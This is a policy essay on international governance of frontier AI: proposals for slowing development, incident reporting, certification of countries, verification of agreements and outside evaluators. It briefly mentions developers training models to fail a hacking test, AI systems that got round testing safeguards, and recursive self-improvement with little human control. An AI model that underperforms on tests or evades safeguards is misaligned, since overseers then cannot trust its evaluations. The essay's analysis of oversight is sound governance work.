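A slow procedure does less harm if the rule doesn't depend on current models. A duty to report serious incidents within 15 days could outlast 28 generations of models. A ban on models that score above 50% on a particular hacking test would be useless once every new model scored that high, and possibly sooner if developers trained their models to fail the test.

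Governments could put lasting duties in the main text and test procedures in an annex that specialists revise several times a year. Many binding annexes already work this way but are revised less often. Some parliaments would object to giving specialists that much power, and companies would find it hard to plan for tests that keep changing. A government that lost a vote on the annex would also need a way to opt out, which would allow some of the differences the agreement was meant to remove.

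### What companies and governments propose

The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown, because those tools did not yet exist. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, who also wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

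In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen in order. By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and the White House had moved towards an incident hotline with China, so part of the last step was under way before Congress had passed any law.

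The November essay outlines that law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and accept audits and resident evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly a company could use each model to build the next, to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) adds that the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

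Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the September essay or its general direction. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, dissented. On the day of the November essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman made a different proposal, under which companies would share limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

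David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs and that the rules would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. Lawmakers could address much of this objection with a revenue threshold like California's. But safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards, and a high threshold would exempt these.

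Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who proposed the plan rather than to its cost. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. This objection applies less to the November essay, which asks Congress for binding rules, although a company that outlines a law can still influence its details.

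In September 2026 Finland led a call for human control of AI, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had got round testing safeguards. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain had not signed the call by 22 September (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

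Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when Britain leads the group. It would commit them to keep AI under human control, and to make developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their safety work. Hassabis has endorsed the idea. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, so officials who run national tests will write the first draft. Their expertise would therefore shape the agreement, and their evidence might too if the draft relies on the institute's results.

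Those results limit what the standards can require. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The standards could therefore specify how to test a model and report its failures, but not a safeguard that officials know is sufficient. The compact would also need support from the United States, whose president had rejected international limits hours before Burnham proposed common standards at the UN.

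### Certifying countries

An older proposal deals with countries that stay out. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed an international body that would certify countries rather than companies or models. Each country would choose its own laws, and the body would check whether they met common minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries advanced chips. The design drew on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization.

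This approach starts with a small agreement, then lets national rules vary, and it uses trade leverage to bring in reluctant governments. But officials would struggle to tell whether a product depended on uncertified AI, because programmers everywhere now use AI to write software. Poorer countries with few specialists might also fail certification while wealthier ones with more dangerous models passed.

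Later research examined whether states could detect cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find unauthorised training runs or data centres, and how a government might evade each one. Some methods, such as satellite images, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, while inspections need its consent. Satellites might reveal a new data centre, but they could not show whether engineers inside an authorised one were already using a new model to build its successor. Enforcing Amodei's wait would require access to the company's own records.

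### What negotiators could use

A national AI regime would be much more useful to negotiators if governments reported its results in a shared template. The template would record the model and version, whether its safeguards were on, what happened, and how often people used the system. If one country reported 12 incidents in 40 million uses and another reported three in five million, the second would have fewer incidents but twice the rate, 0.6 per million uses against 0.3, though three incidents are too few to be sure of the difference. Without the number of uses, readers would probably conclude that the second country had the lower rate.

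A template's designers have to choose its categories before they know which failures matter. A form that covered only collisions, for example, would have missed Waymo's failures at roadworks. Adding an open question about unexpected behaviour and revising the template every year would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Governments would also need a rule requiring them to send the results to other countries. So far, such a rule exists only for AI sandboxes within the EU. A reporting rule may lead companies to look less hard for failures they would have to report, and an incident report may describe a weakness that attackers can still use. Governments may also treat reports on hacking as intelligence.

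Regulators could address the first difficulty by sparing companies a penalty if they report promptly. American aviation has long used a similar system, in which pilots who quickly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid punishment. To address the others, governments could exchange urgent warnings in confidence and publish a summary once companies have fixed the weakness. The hotline between the United States and China might carry such warnings, but each government would still choose what to report.

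Finally, someone other than the company or its government would need to check the results. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR, an AI safety nonprofit. METR reported the following month that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Negotiators setting a waiting period would need a figure like this, and would have more reason to trust it if it came from an outside group.

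Outside evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months are open to capture, the same risk Allen warned of in fintech sandboxes. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also restrict their access later. Countries without their own evaluators would depend on foreign judgement, even if they accepted Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise. Evaluators from several countries, with the right to publish their disagreements, would be harder to dismiss. But the leading developers are American and Chinese, so both governments would have to let the evaluators in.
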